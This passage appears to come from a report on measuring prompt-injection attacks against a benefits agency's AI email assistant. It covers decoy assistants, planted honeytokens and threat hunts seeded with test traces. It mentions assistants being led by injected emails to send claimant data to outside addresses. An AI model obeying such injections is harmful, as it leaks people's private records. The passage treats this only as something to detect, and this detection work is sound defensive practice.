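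Britain's NCSC has been testing decoys on a national scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, it plans to have at least 5,000 on the British internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 200,000 in cloud services. Decoys inside networks could reveal intruders that a server on the open internet would miss. But 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use such tools, so an outside analyst may never see many of the results. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* also reports the NCSC's warning that decoys could give their owners a false sense of security.

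The benefits agency could build a more relevant decoy by connecting a copy of its assistant to a mailbox full of invented claimants. The copy would need the same model, permissions and mail rules, and the agency would block and record anything the copy tried to send. This would show which injections arrive and whether the assistant obeys them. But it would be a poor way to measure how often they arrive. At the rate found on GitHub, 0.3 attacks per million items, a decoy that received 10,000 messages a year would receive an attack less than once every 300 years on average.

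### Planted markers

A planted marker, or honeytoken, is false data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The agency could add invented claimants to its real records, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a stranger emailed one of those addresses, the agency would know its data had leaked, even if no caseworker had noticed anything odd.

Markers are much better at catching large leaks than small ones. If 100 of 100,000 records are invented, a leak of one randomly chosen record has a 0.1% chance of including a marker, while a leak of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Even when a leak includes a marker, it doesn't reveal the theft until the thief uses the false details. Marked records can't show how the data left, so the agency would still need logs to find out whether the assistant was responsible.

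Hammouchi and Lenzini planted false access keys and other markers, and recorded no use of any of them in eight weeks. Nobody had put the keys where thieves would find them, so there was little chance that anyone would use one. The researchers therefore called the result "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world", and did not conclude that criminals had no interest in stolen keys.

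### Log reviews and threat hunts

Reviewing stored logs is the most direct way to improve the agency's estimate. A reviewer could list every message that an assistant sent to an address not in the claimant's file, then read the email that prompted it. Investigators running a threat hunt go further and assume that an attacker has already succeeded, then look for traces that triggered no alarm.

Heuer recalls that before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence agencies had reported no sign that it would do so soon. India had good reason to hide its preparations. Heuer therefore advises analysts to ask, before they write that there is no evidence of something, whether they could expect to see any if it were true.

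Investigators can use a threat hunt to answer Heuer's question with a number. Before the hunt begins, authorised testers add realistic traces of successful injections to the logs without telling the investigators where they are. If the investigators find 16 of 20, the hunt's measured sensitivity is 80%. A hunt through a year of logs from 50 assistants then covers 50 × 0.8 = 40 effective system-years. If it finds no real attack, the likelihood ratio for the high rate against the low rate is e^(−0.019 × 40), or 0.47, where 0.019 is the difference between the two rates.

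That is about as informative as a year with no reported incidents across all 500 assistants under the law that triples reporting. A hunt of the same quality across 200 assistants would have a ratio of about 0.05 and lower the probability of the high rate from 37% to 3%. The agencies should choose the assistants at random, because any volunteered for a hunt may have better security than the rest.

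Finding 16 in only 20 tests is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 56% to 94%, so the ratio for 50 assistants could be between 0.59 (at 56%) and 0.41 (at 94%). The tests should include subtle injections as well as crude ones.

When nobody can plant tests, comparing the results of two search methods gives a partial check for missed attacks. Hammouchi and Lenzini first looked for hidden programs among the requests their system had flagged as odd. They then searched every stored request with a different method, ignoring the flags. Both searches found the same key-stealing program, and the second turned up only three further items, all harmless images. Such agreement doesn't rule out attacks that both methods miss. Hammouchi and Lenzini list what both could have missed, including programs encoded in other ways and code sent to one imitated service that had failed to save it.
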